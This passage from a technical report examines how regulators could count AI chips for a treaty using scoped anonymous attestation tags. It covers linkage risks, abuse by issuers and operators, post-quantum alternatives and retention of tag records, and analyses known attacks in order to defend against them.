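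The monitor cannot answer in a chip's place unless it also has the chip's credential. But a chip that can send its secret to a monitor has an export command, which an operator could try to abuse by posing as the monitor. The neutral counter gets the same total from one extra tag per month and never receives a secret. A monitor makes sense only if the states also want someone to be able to investigate individual chips.

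### Counting sketches

Companies that count visitors to large websites often keep a sketch, a small summary from which they can estimate the number of distinct visitors, instead of a full list. The most widely used kind is HyperLogLog. If it counted tags, it would work like this:

1. It hashes each tag to a string of random-looking bits.
2. The first few bits select one of a fixed number of registers, each of which stores a small number.
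3. It counts the zeros at the start of the remaining bits. If there are more than the number in the register, it replaces that number.

Long runs of zeros are rare, so high numbers in the registers indicate many different tags. Adding the same tag again does not change the sketch. To merge two sketches, the regulators keep the larger number for each register, so 5 in A's sketch and 7 in B's become 7. The result is the same as adding the tags from both lists to one sketch, so a chip that answered both regulators counts once. The regulators must use the same hash function and, as with private union size, tags from a shared scope.

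The typical error is 1.04 divided by the square root of the number of registers. With 32,768 registers, which take up 25 kilobytes, the error is about 0.6 per cent, or 55 chips in 9,500. With 512 registers it is about 4.6 per cent, or 437 chips.

*Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* (Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin, 2018) shows that sketches are not safe to exchange, even though they contain no complete tags. If B has A's sketch, B can test whether A counted a certain chip by adding that chip's tag to the sketch. If a register changes, A did not count the chip, and if nothing changes, A probably did.

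Desfontaines and colleagues measured how often this test gives a false match, using random entries and 32,768 registers. In sketches of 1,000 entries, the false match rate was at most 5.5 per cent for any absent entry. In sketches of 10,000, the highest rate was 33 per cent, but a tenth of absent entries had a rate of at most 3.8 per cent.

In the example, A counted 1,500 of B's 5,000 chips, so B would start with a probability of 30 per cent for each chip. If the test finds no change and the false-match rate is 3.8 per cent, the probability rises to

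0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.038) = 92 per cent.

Even at the highest rate, 33 per cent, it rises to more than 56 per cent. These rates are for 10,000 entries, and a sketch of A's 6,000 tags would give B somewhat better information.

Other sketches have the same problem. Desfontaines and colleagues prove that a sketch that stays accurate after any number of merges must keep traces of what it has counted. Adding random noise either makes merging inaccurate or fails to stop the attack.

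The proof does not rule out every private estimate. Two regulators that merge their data once a month do not need unlimited merging, so noise might protect the chips in a single published total. But a full list of 11,000 tags takes only about half a megabyte, so the regulators do not need a sketch to save space.

Desfontaines and colleagues suggest mixing a secret value into the hash, or letting analysts merge sketches and read estimates without seeing the sketches. In both cases someone has to guard the secret or the sketches. If the regulators can agree on a party to do that, that party could count joint tags exactly instead.

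### Accuracy against linkage

For a first system, the second tag for a neutral counter looks like the best choice. It gives an exact count, it needs no new cryptography, and a leak of the counter's list would not link any records. The table compares it with the alternatives for the same 9,500 chips.

| Method | Distinct count | Who could join the records of the 1,500 chips that answered both regulators |
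|---|---|---|
| Separate scopes | Between 6,000 and 11,000 | Nobody |
| Shared scope | 9,500 | A and B together |
| Second tag for a neutral counter | 9,500 | Nobody, if the chips send it separately |
| Link proofs | 9,500 if all 1,500 chips give one, otherwise too high | A and B, for each chip that gives a proof |
| Proofs of absence from A's list | At least 9,500 | Nobody, but B learns which of its chips A probably counted |
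| Converter | 9,500 | The converter, if it obtains the regulators' files |
| Private union size | 9,500 | A and B, if they merge their lists |
| Monitor | 9,500 | The monitor, for every month and every regulator |
| HyperLogLog with 32,768 registers | 9,500, with a typical error of 55 | A and B, if they merge their lists; with only the other's sketch, each can guess which of its chips the other counted |

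## Stopping regulators and chip makers from linking more than agreed

A chip's tags are unlinkable only between different scopes, so whoever writes the scope decides how much anyone can link. The literature on direct anonymous attestation (DAA) calls this "user-controlled" linkability. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2008), the user's computer negotiates with the verifier over whether its transactions will be linkable.

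The regulator has to set the scope, because an operator that chose its own scopes could get a new tag from the same chip each time and have it counted more than once. Kalos and Bernstein allow the holder to pick the scope if it wants to present itself under a pseudonym, and the verifier to pick it if it needs to recognise a returning holder.

Choosing the scope gives the regulator a lot of power. Camenisch notes in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* that an application can get anything from full identification to full anonymity, depending on how often it changes the scope. Kalos and Bernstein's scheme accepts any string of bytes as a context. If a regulator used the scope "Inspectorate" with no date, every tag would become a permanent serial number, even though the cryptography was working as designed. Operators therefore need rules about which scopes regulators may use, and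 someone to check that regulators follow them.

### Old, long and shared scopes

Suppose a regulator asks chips in February to answer for "December 2026". Each chip repeats its December tag, so the regulator can extend its December records into February. If a chip also gives its February tag over the same connection, the regulator can link that chip's records from the two months.

The chip can prevent this by storing the latest month it has answered for and refusing requests for earlier months. It also needs a limit on the length of an epoch, because a request with the scope "2026 to 2031" would pass that check.

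A scope can also link too much within one month. Smyth and colleagues warn that a verifier can link activity across its applications if they share a basename, and that several verifiers sharing a basename can do the same. A regulator that used one scope for a firmware count and a survey of electricity use could combine both sets of records for each chip. Operators can weigh the risk of two regulators sharing a scope only if the regulators disclose it.

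The operator can notice when two regulators use the same scope, because every request passes through its host computers. But if regulator A queried a chip at its previous owner's site and regulator B used the same scope after the sale, the new operator would miss the reuse. A public list of scopes would reveal it.

No check stops regulator A from querying chips for regulator B and passing on the results. But B would receive only tags from A's scope, which do not match the tags in B's own files.

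### One name for enrolment and counting

When a chip enrols in DAA, it shows a tag whose scope is the issuer's name, and the issuer knows which chip the tag belongs to. Smyth and colleagues found that if a verifier also uses the issuer's name as its scope, the chip shows the same tag again, and the issuer can look up which chip it is.

Suppose "Chip Authority" hashes to 4 in the small group from earlier examples. The chip with secret 3 shows 4³ = 18 at enrolment, and the issuer writes 18 beside the chip's factory key in its register. If a regulator later sends "Chip Authority" as its scope, the chip answers with 18, and the register shows which chip it is.

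This could happen by accident. Smyth and colleagues give the example of an online service that registers its users and later checks them, and would naturally use the same name for both steps. A ministry that certified chips and also counted them would be in the same position.

They proposed putting a 0 in front of the name at enrolment and a 1 in front of it afterwards, before hashing. If "0Chip Authority" hashes to 4 and "1Chip Authority" to 9, the chip shows 18 at enrolment and 9³ = 16 when it answers. The two tags no longer match, even though the name is the same. The change affected only the host's software, not the security chip. Smyth and colleagues believed it was safe but had not yet proved it.

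Kalos and Bernstein's enrolment avoids the problem because the issuer sees only a commitment, which hides the chip's part of the secret, a. The problem comes back if a designer adds a value a·B for recognising chips that return after a repair. The issuer knows the other part of the secret, r, and can compute

a·B + r·B = (a + r)·B = x·B,

which is the chip's tag for that scope. Such a design would also need separate prefixes.

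### Marking chips with the issuer's public key

To check an answer, a regulator has to know which of the issuer's public keys to use. In 2007, Rudolph pointed out that an issuer could exploit this by certifying each chip under a different key and recording which chip got which key. A regulator could then report the key behind an answer to the issuer and learn the chip's identity. This would work even though the chip's tag changes every month, because its key stays the same. An issuer could also use one key for each small batch of chips. With 1,000 keys for 100,000 chips, each answer could be traced to a group of only 100.

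Leung, Chen and Mitchell argue in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that marking chips on a large scale would take a lot of computation and be easy to detect. In the original scheme, the issuer had to perform at least 160 exponentiations for each new key. The verifier might also have to try every key on every answer if answers did not come with their key.

The argument that using many keys would take too much computation is weak today. Making a BBS public key takes a single multiplication. If each check takes 7 milliseconds, a regulator with a 64-core server could try each of 100,000 keys on each of 100,000 answers in at most 13 days. The regulator would not need this search if each answer included an identifier for its key.

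The argument from detection is stronger. An honest regulator that logged the keys it received would soon notice an issuer with thousands of them. Marking one important chip is harder to detect because it takes only two keys. Leung and colleagues note that repeating tags help, since they let a verifier compare how many different chips use each key. A verifier that found 99,999 chips under one key and one chip under another would have reason to be suspicious.

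Operators can compare keys too. If one of an operator's 10,000 chips has a different key from the rest, the operator can send that chip back. But if the issuer uses a different key for each customer, all the keys at a site match, and the operator has to compare them with another operator's. Comparing keys requires no trusted third party, but it works only if enough operators take part.

Leung and colleagues also consider an auditor that publishes how many chips use each issuer key. Chips could report which issuer key they use and identify themselves with their factory keys, but the auditor would then learn their identities. If they reported with tags instead, a dishonest issuer could use phantom chips to make a rare key look common. Having an outside authority certify every issuer key would mean trusting that authority instead. Leung and colleagues found no perfect solution, and DAA itself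 cannot stop an issuer from using many keys.

The numbers in the issuer's public key can also make answers linkable. In the original scheme, the issuer chose the group in which chips computed their tags, and Smyth and colleagues warn that a bad choice would let it link answers. The issuer therefore had to publish evidence that it had chosen properly, and one user could check this evidence on behalf of many. Newer schemes use a standard curve, so the issuer has no such choice.

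### Chips built to leak

A dishonest maker could build chips that replace a random number in their answers with an encrypted serial number, as a tampered TPM could. It could also have each chip derive its secret from its serial number, which would let the maker compute the chip's tag for any scope. The issuer's contribution to the secret doesn't protect against this if the issuer is the maker.

Testing the chip would not reveal this, because the operator sees only its output. Inspecting the hardware is also difficult. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers whether states could rely on attestation hardware to verify an AI treaty, and concludes that the biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit.

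The operator can protect itself without opening the chip if its host adds random numbers of its own. The repair to the TPM 2.0 interface does this for one number in the signature, and the same idea works for the secret and the proof. Here is an example in the small group, leaving out the credential:

1. At enrolment, the chip contributes the secret 3 and the host contributes 7, so x = 10. With base 4, the December tag is 4¹⁰ = 6. A maker that knows only the chip's part would expect 4³ = 18.
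2. To answer, the chip picks a mask, 6, and sends the host 4⁶ = 2.
3. The host picks its own mask, 2, and computes 4² = 16. It multiplies the two results to get 2 × 16 = 9, which goes into the hash. Suppose the hash gives c = 5.
4. The chip returns 6 + 5 × 3 = 21, which wraps around to 10. The host checks this response against the chip's part of the tag, 18.
5. The host computes its own response, 2 + 5 × 7 = 37, which wraps around to 4. It adds the two responses and sends the regulator 10 + 4 = 14, which wraps around to 3.
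6. The regulator checks that 4³ = 9 × 6⁵. Both sides equal 18.

The host's mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, so the final response is too, whatever mask the chip chose. The chip has to send its result before it sees the host's mask. Otherwise it could try different masks until the combined value carried a hidden message.

The host's numbers do not make the count less reliable. A tag contains no mask, so it stays the same when the masks change. The issuer's register also prevents the host from enrolling again with a new secret.

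One narrow leak remains, because the chip sees c before it responds and the regulator sees c too. A dishonest chip could pretend to fail whenever the first bit of c was not the one it wanted to send, so each successful answer would carry one bit. Numbering 10 million chips takes 24 bits, so if the regulator polled daily under a monthly scope, the chip could reveal its serial number in 24 days. But it would fail about as often as it succeeded, and an operator that logged failures would notice.

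A stricter design would ask the chip only for values that have a single correct result, which the host can check. The chip could then not hide anything in its choice of values, but existing security chips would need larger changes.

The host should also read the chip's state report before forwarding it. The host can withhold a report that contains an unexpected number, though it cannot alter a signed report.

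### A scope text with fixed fields

Smyth and colleagues propose building the scope from facts that the host can check, such as the application, the verifier's identity and public key, and the start and expiry dates. A scope for a chip count might read:

> answer / Treaty Inspectorate, key 7F3A / approved-firmware count / 2026-12-01 to 2026-12-31

The inspectorate would sign each request with key 7F3A. The fields expose several of the abuses described above.

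| Field | Value | Abuse it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Answer | The issuer asks for this scope during enrolment |
| Authority | Treaty Inspectorate, key 7F3A | Another regulator sends the same text but cannot sign the request |
| Purpose | Approved-firmware count | The inspectorate sends the text with an electricity survey |
| Epoch | 1 to 31 December 2026 | The request arrives in February, or the end date is in 2031 |

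The purpose should not be free text, because rewording it would give each chip a second valid tag. Regulators could instead choose purposes from a fixed list.

The purpose field is the weakest of the four because it records why a regulator said it wanted the answers but cannot stop the regulator from using them for something else.

### Publishing scopes and keys

An operator sees only the requests and keys that reach its own site. If regulators had to publish every scope before using it, anyone could look for missing dates, long epochs and duplicates. Issuers could publish their public keys in the same place, with the number of chips enrolled under each key.

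*Key Consistency and Discovery* (Davidson, 2023) surveys ways for users of an internet service to make sure they all have the same key. One is a public log to which the service can only add entries. A log helps only if someone checks it, and Davidson notes that most software for web certificates accepts a certificate without checking its receipt from the log. According to Gloria Z, companies that offer private AI services also need to publish such logs or give outsiders another way to audit their code.

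The keeper of the list could show different versions to different operators. Davidson suggests fetching keys from several independent sources, and one IETF draft describes a protocol for comparing mirrored copies. In another IETF draft, an intermediary checks that all the clients behind it see the same issuer key. A data centre's gateway could run the same check for its chips.

The list would be short. Twenty regulators, each running two counts a month, would publish 480 scopes a year. Operators could download the whole list, so its keeper would not learn which entries interested them.

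Issuers should also have to keep each key for a minimum time. Davidson warns that a service can divide its users into small groups by changing keys often. If a maker enrolled a million chips a year and changed its key weekly, each chip's key would reveal the week it was enrolled, and only about 19,000 chips would share that key. If the maker changed its key yearly, a million chips would share it, but a thief who stole the key could do more damage.

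The table shows who can perform each check. Because the maker writes the chip's firmware, an operator that distrusts the maker should repeat the chip's checks on its own host where possible.

| Way to link more | Chip | Operator | Public, using the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired or overlong scope | Refuses to answer | Reads the dates in each request | Reads the published dates |
| Two regulators use one scope | Checks who signed the request | Compares requests at its own site | Looks for duplicates |
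| One name for enrolment and counting | Uses separate prefixes | Checks the prefixes if the host does the hashing | Compares issuers' and regulators' names |
| Marking by public key | Cannot detect it alone | Compares keys within its site and with other operators | Compares the number of chips under each key |
| Leaking chip | Cannot be trusted to check itself | Adds random numbers and logs failures | Cannot detect it |

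### Collecting less under each tag

A regulator can also agree to hold less information under each tag. Camenisch proposes separating the check for repeated use from the service the user wants. In a chip count, a counting office would receive the chip's tag, check that the chip had not already answered that month, and issue a one-time certificate. The chip would then send its state report to the inspectorate with the certificate but not the tag.

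Nobody can match the certificate to the tag. The certificate works once, with one verifier, and only for the chip that received it. The inspectorate can therefore count certificates and add up performance classes, while the counting office has tags but no information about the chips. In Camenisch's design, one organisation can do both jobs without being able to join the records. The drawback, as with other one-time tokens, is that the inspectorate cannot recognise a chip it has checked before.

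### When an operator refuses a scope

Smyth and colleagues let the host keep a blacklist of scopes it will no longer use. In a data centre, this would let the operator refuse the regulator's requests. An operator that wanted to under-report its chips could object to a trivial formatting error in the December scope and withhold answers from 3,000 of its 10,000 chips.

The operator could get the same result by disconnecting those chips, so the right to refuse mainly gives it an excuse. Either way, a regulator with production records can see that 3,000 chips are missing. If the records are uncertain by 2 per cent, the operator could hold back 200 chips without drawing attention. Without an independent total, the regulator might not notice the refusal.

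Rules can stop operators from using a faulty scope as an excuse when chips fail to answer. Regulators could publish each scope two weeks in advance and require operators to object before the count begins. If an objection were justified, the regulator would issue a corrected scope, and any chip that then failed to answer would count as missing. Others could use the published text to judge whether the operator had objected to a plain breach of the agreement, such as an end date in 2031, or to a trivial error, such as a misplaced comma.

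An objection to a scope's wording should also apply to every chip that receives the scope. If the wording breaks the rules, none of the 10,000 chips should answer, so an operator that submits 7,000 answers cannot use the wording to justify withholding the other 3,000.

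## What stored tags reveal if the cryptography is broken

Rules about scopes and keys limit linking only while nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem. A large quantum computer could solve it with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, and a mathematical discovery might make it solvable on ordinary computers. In either case, anyone who had kept old tags could work out which ones came from the same chip, and an operator could forge credentials for chips that do not exist. New cryptography can prevent the forgery if regulators adopt it in time, but it cannot protect tags that someone has already stored.

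### Joining old records

A chip with secret x shows the tag K = x·B, and anyone can compute the base B from the scope. Someone who can solve discrete logarithms can recover x from a single December tag, compute x·B for every other scope, and look up the results among the stored tags. In the small group from earlier examples, the December tag 18 with base 4 gives the secret 3, so the same chip's January tag, with base 9, is 9³ = 16.

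The attacker must compute one discrete logarithm per chip, however many scopes the chip has answered in. If each logarithm took an hour, the attacker could recover the full history of a chip of interest in an hour, but joining the records of all 10,000 chips at a site would take 417 days.

Joined records do not necessarily show which physical chip they came from. In Kalos and Bernstein's enrolment, the issuer holds only a commitment that fits every possible secret, so no amount of computing power can recover the secret from it. Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) gives less protection because the issuer stores an enrolment tag beside each chip's factory key. Solving that tag for x would link every record the chip ever left to its factory key. A repair check based on a·B would carry the same risk, since the issuer already knows the other part of the secret.

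### Forging new counts

The issuer's public key is its private number multiplied by a fixed point. An operator that can solve discrete logarithms can recover the private number, sign any number of secrets, and produce a valid tag from each, which lets it raise the distinct count without limit. Identity-based attestation has the same weakness, because the certificates and keys in today's AI chips also rely on elliptic curves.

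A count that the regulator checked before the break is still correct. But the stored proofs can no longer convince anyone else, because anybody could have forged them after the break and backdated them. A regulator that wants to show its December 2026 proofs to an auditor in 2035 needs evidence that they existed in 2026, such as a hash of them recorded in a public log that year.

### A polynomial in place of one secret

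Kalos and Bernstein's draft includes a partial remedy for the joining of old records. The chip holds N secrets, x₀ to x_{N−1}, and the issuer signs all of them, adding its own random number to the last one. For each scope, the chip does the following:

1. It hashes the scope to a point B, as before.
2. It hashes the scope again, this time to a number z.
3. It computes p(z) = x₀ + x₁·z + x₂·z² + … + x_{N−1}·z^{N−1}.
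4. It shows the tag K = p(z)·B.

The tag still repeats within a scope, so the count works as before. With N = 1 the formula gives the ordinary tag, x·B.

Someone who solves the discrete logarithm of K now gets only p(z), one value of the polynomial, and not the secrets. Any N values at N different points fit exactly one polynomial with N coefficients, just as any two points fit one line. So for any N tags an attacker picks from N different scopes, some set of secrets would have produced them all, whether or not they came from one chip.

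For example, suppose there are two chips and N = 2. Let z be 1 in December, 2 in January and 3 in February, with arithmetic modulo 11. The first chip's polynomial is 3 + 2z and the second's is 7 + 3z.

| Chip secrets | p(z) in December | p(z) in January | p(z) in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 7 and 3 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

With base 4, the December tags are 4⁵ = 12 and 4¹⁰ = 6. The attacker recovers the exponents 5 and 10 from them, and 7 and 2 from the January tags. It then wants to know whether 5 belongs with 7 or with 2.

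Pairing 5 with 7 and 10 with 2 gives the true secrets. Pairing 5 with 2 gives a chip with the secrets 8 and 8, and pairing 10 with 7 gives one with the secrets 2 and 8. Chips generate their secrets at random, so these chips are just as likely to exist as the true ones, and the attacker learns nothing about the pairing.

Only the true pairing matches the February values. It gives 9 and 5, which both appear, while the swapped pairing gives 10 and 4, neither of which appears. A wrong pairing could match by chance in a group this small, but on a real curve the probability is negligible.

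The operator must not be able to choose how many secrets a chip uses. Otherwise, in December, the first chip could show one tag for 3 + 2 = 5 and another for 3 alone, and be counted twice. The issuer therefore signs the number of secrets, N, as part of the credential, and the regulator's check fails unless the chip has used all N. The regulator needs to know N for this check, and a chip with an unusual N would stand out, so every chip should have the same N.

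The draft gives two different limits on M, the number of scopes whose tags the attackers have pooled. It first says that tags are unlinkable if N > M, which allows at most N − 1 scopes, but then restates the limit as at most N. The example supports the second version, since two secrets protected two tags. The draft proves neither version and notes only that a proof is still to come. Until then, a designer could issue one more secret than the plan requires, which adds 32 bytes to each proof.

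The rest of the answer does not need this repair because, according to the draft, BBS proofs stay unlinkable even against a quantum computer, so only the tags can identify a chip.

### What 180 scopes cost

Suppose three regulators each count chips monthly for five years. That makes

3 × 12 × 5 = 180 scopes,

so each chip needs about 180 secrets. In the earlier five-attribute example, a BBS proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden value: four attributes, the random number s and the secrets. With 180 secrets it takes

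272 + (4 + 1 + 180) × 32 = 6,192 bytes,

compared with 464 bytes for one secret. Other plans need different allowances:

| Plan for five years | Secrets | Proof size |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator, monthly scopes | 60 | 2.4 kilobytes |
| Three regulators, monthly scopes | 180 | 6.2 kilobytes |
| The same, with a monthly joint count | 240 | 8.1 kilobytes |
| One regulator, daily scopes | 1,825 | 58.8 kilobytes |

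Polling a chip repeatedly in one scope uses no more of the allowance than polling it once, because the chip returns the same tag each time. Short epochs use up the allowance fastest, even though they are meant to protect the chip.

With 180 secrets, monthly answers from 100,000 chips come to 624 megabytes, which is easy to store and send. Making the proof takes longer than with one secret because each added secret requires one more point multiplication, raising the total from 15 to 194. A security processor that needed five seconds for one secret would need a little over a minute for 180. The host can't take over the added work because that work involves the secrets' masks.

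The secrets take up 5,760 bytes of protected storage. A chip could save that space by deriving them all from one stored random number with a hash function. The privacy of its past tags would then no longer be unconditional. It would depend on the hash function, which is much safer to rely on than the hardness of discrete logarithms.

The construction is also incompatible with some features built on ordinary tags. Diaz and Lehmann's link proofs, for example, add up tags that share one multiplier x. This construction uses a different multiplier in every scope, so it would need new link proofs.

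### When the allowance runs out

When a chip answers in its 181st scope, the tag is still valid and the count is still right. But anyone who holds all 181 tags and can solve discrete logarithms can now test whether they lie on one polynomial.

The attacker still has to decide which tags to test. With N = 2 and 10,000 chips, there are 100 million ways to pair a December tag with a January tag. Each pair predicts a February value, and the attacker can look them all up in minutes. With N = 180, trying every combination is infeasible, but coding theory has faster methods for related problems, and a shared outage may already have led the attacker to suspect that certain tags belong together, so it would be unwise to rely on the search being hard.

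The chip therefore needs a protected counter of the scopes it has used. If it stopped at 180 scopes, it would drop out of the count. It can instead enrol again with new secrets, as after a repair, and switch credentials at the start of an epoch. All chips should switch in the same month, because otherwise the expiry date would reveal when each one enrolled.

A hostile regulator could also use up the allowance deliberately by inventing scopes. At one minute per answer, a chip would answer 180 of them in three hours. The chip should answer only scopes on the published list, and each regulator should be able to add only a limited number.

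### Anonymous attestation from other mathematics

Extra secrets do not prevent forged credentials. Preventing forgery requires post-quantum cryptography, which rests on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised ML-DSA for ordinary signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys, but neither provides anonymous attestation. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

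A lattice version of a scoped tag multiplies a value computed from the scope by the chip's secret and adds a small random error. As a toy example, suppose numbers wrap around at 101, the scope hashes to 37, and the secret is 5. The product, 185, wraps around to 84. With errors of at most 1, the chip might give 85 in one answer and 83 in the next, while a chip with secret 9 gives a number near 30. The regulator treats tags that differ by at most 2 as coming from one chip. The chip must also prove that its error is small, because otherwise it could add 40 and be counted as a new chip. Real schemes use hundreds of such numbers because a single one does not hide the secret.

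*Obscura-PQ* (2026) implements a lattice-based linkable ring signature, which shows that one member of a listed group signed and reveals whether the same member signs again. Its code is public, and its measurements come from the Algorand blockchain's test network. Such signatures usually give each key one tag for all purposes, which is suitable for detecting when a coin is spent twice, but a chip count would need a tag that changes with the scope.

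The security proof of *Obscura-PQ* is also more limited than a treaty would need. Because of how it models the hash function, it covers only attackers with ordinary computers, and the software differs in places from the scheme analysed in the proof. The proof also guarantees only that the signer knows a relaxed version of the secret. Before using the scheme to count chips, a designer would have to rule out that one chip could exploit this looser guarantee to produce several valid tags.

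*Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) describes a scheme closer to what a regulator needs. It resembles the n-times authentication described earlier, but each verifier sets its own limit. If the limit is one and each month is treated as a separate verifier, the scheme serves as a scoped tag. The attributes could carry the chip's performance class.

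Hash functions offer a more conservative route, and scopes fit it naturally:

1. At enrolment, the chip gives the issuer a hash of its long random secret x. The issuer rejects duplicates.
2. The issuer arranges the hashes in a tree, in which every entry is the hash of the two below it, and publishes the top entry.
3. To answer, the chip shows H(x, scope) as its tag. It proves in zero knowledge that the hash of the same x is in the tree.

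There is no limit on the number of scopes. With a million chips the tree has 20 levels, so the proof has to cover 22 hash calculations: 20 in the tree, one for the enrolled value and one for the tag. Hash functions are designed without the simple structure that keeps BBS proofs short, and general-purpose proofs of this kind range from tens of kilobytes to megabytes. If each chip sent one 500-kilobyte proof a month, 100,000 chips would send 50 gigabytes a month, which is inconvenient but manageable. A small security processor probably could not make such a proof, so the host would have to.

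The simplest post-quantum design is to go back to an authority that certifies one new key per chip per month. Each answer would contain the new ML-DSA public key and two signatures, one from the authority and one from the chip. In the smallest version of ML-DSA this takes

1,312 + 2 × 2,420 = 6,152 bytes,

almost exactly the size of a proof with 180 secrets. Regulators could never link the keys mathematically, because each one is freshly random. The authority's records would link them all, however, which is the defect that DAA was meant to remove.

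| Design | Does it support scopes? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice ring signature | Not in its usual form | One tag for all purposes |
| Lattice k-times authentication | Yes, with a limit of one per month | Needs adapting and testing for chips |
| Hash tree with a general proof | Yes, without limit | Large, slow proofs |
| Monthly ML-DSA keys | Yes, one key per scope | The authority can link everything |

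In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain problems on structured lattices, the kind behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, finds that the attack is far slower than earlier ones when applied to those standards. Against their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack becomes more competitive as the individual structured components get larger, and the standards fix that size at 256. An anonymous credential that uses larger components would need its own assessment.

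Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for using them. Unstructured lattices are less efficient, so using them in a treaty would mean accepting larger data sizes in exchange for more confidence in their security.

CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. These make forgery harder, because if each chip must show a valid elliptic-curve answer and a valid lattice answer, an operator has to break both schemes to invent a chip. But they weaken privacy, because an attacker who breaks either scheme can use that scheme's tags to join the records. Using the many-secret construction for the elliptic-curve tag would leave privacy dependent on the lattice tag alone.

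### The announcement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posing no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

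The statement names no algorithms, so it does not show that scoped tags are affected. NIST had not named any either a day earlier, when Soghoian (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

The best clue is an advisory in which the National Security Agency (NSA) tells operators of sensitive US systems to record which algorithms they use, and to look in particular for those outside its approved lists. Its examples include pairing-based cryptography and most elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. BBS credentials and the four-point version of DAA need pairings.

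Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He counts pairing-based systems as further evidence, since they mostly use groups of about that size. The curve in the BBS draft, BLS12-381, has a 255-bit group despite its name. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. Earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, says the NSA typically approves only one algorithm of each type, so leaving others out does not mean they are insecure.

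Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company was briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA (an older public-key system) or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He may have been deliberately cautious rather than describing the discovery itself.

Hurst's objection is sound, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. But if Valsorda is right, scoped tags are worse off than ordinary signatures. The advisory accepts P-384 as a stopgap, and an H100 already has a 384-bit key, but pairing-based credentials cannot move to P-384 because it has no usable pairing. Starting a new treaty system on BLS12-381 before the details are public would be hard to justify.

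### How long to keep tag records

The announcement matters for retention even if it does not concern these tags, because it shows that a break can happen without a quantum computer and with little public warning. A regulator needs December's tags while it is counting and while anyone may still dispute the result. If disputes must begin within 90 days, the regulator holds about four months of tags at a time. A break would then link at most four months of a chip's history in the regulator's files, compared with 60 months if it kept all tags for five years.

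After that, the regulator can keep the total and the number of chips in each class. If it also wants each chip's outages and firmware changes for December, it can replace every tag with a random label and delete the tag. Each chip's December records stay linked to one another, but nobody can compute from the label which January records belong to the same chip.

The regulator must delete the proofs as well as the tags. Suppose it keeps its December proofs without the tags, and an attacker recovers 10,000 ordinary single secrets from another regulator's file. The attacker can compute the missing December tag for each secret and test it against each proof by checking whether the hash matches. At most 100 million such tests would match every secret to its December proof. After the break, the proofs would be poor evidence anyway, unless the regulator had fixed their date beforehand.

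Outsiders may also hold copies, since the NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Valsorda expects that connections protected only by ordinary elliptic curves could become readable much sooner than people had assumed. The data centre's gateway should therefore send its answers over a connection that uses ML-KEM, which protects the answers from eavesdroppers but not from the regulator that receives them.

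An operator cannot check that a regulator has deleted its stored tags, because the regulator could have kept a hidden copy. The number of secrets should therefore be large enough to cover every scope in which a chip will answer before it next enrols, assuming that all the regulators keep every tag and pool them.
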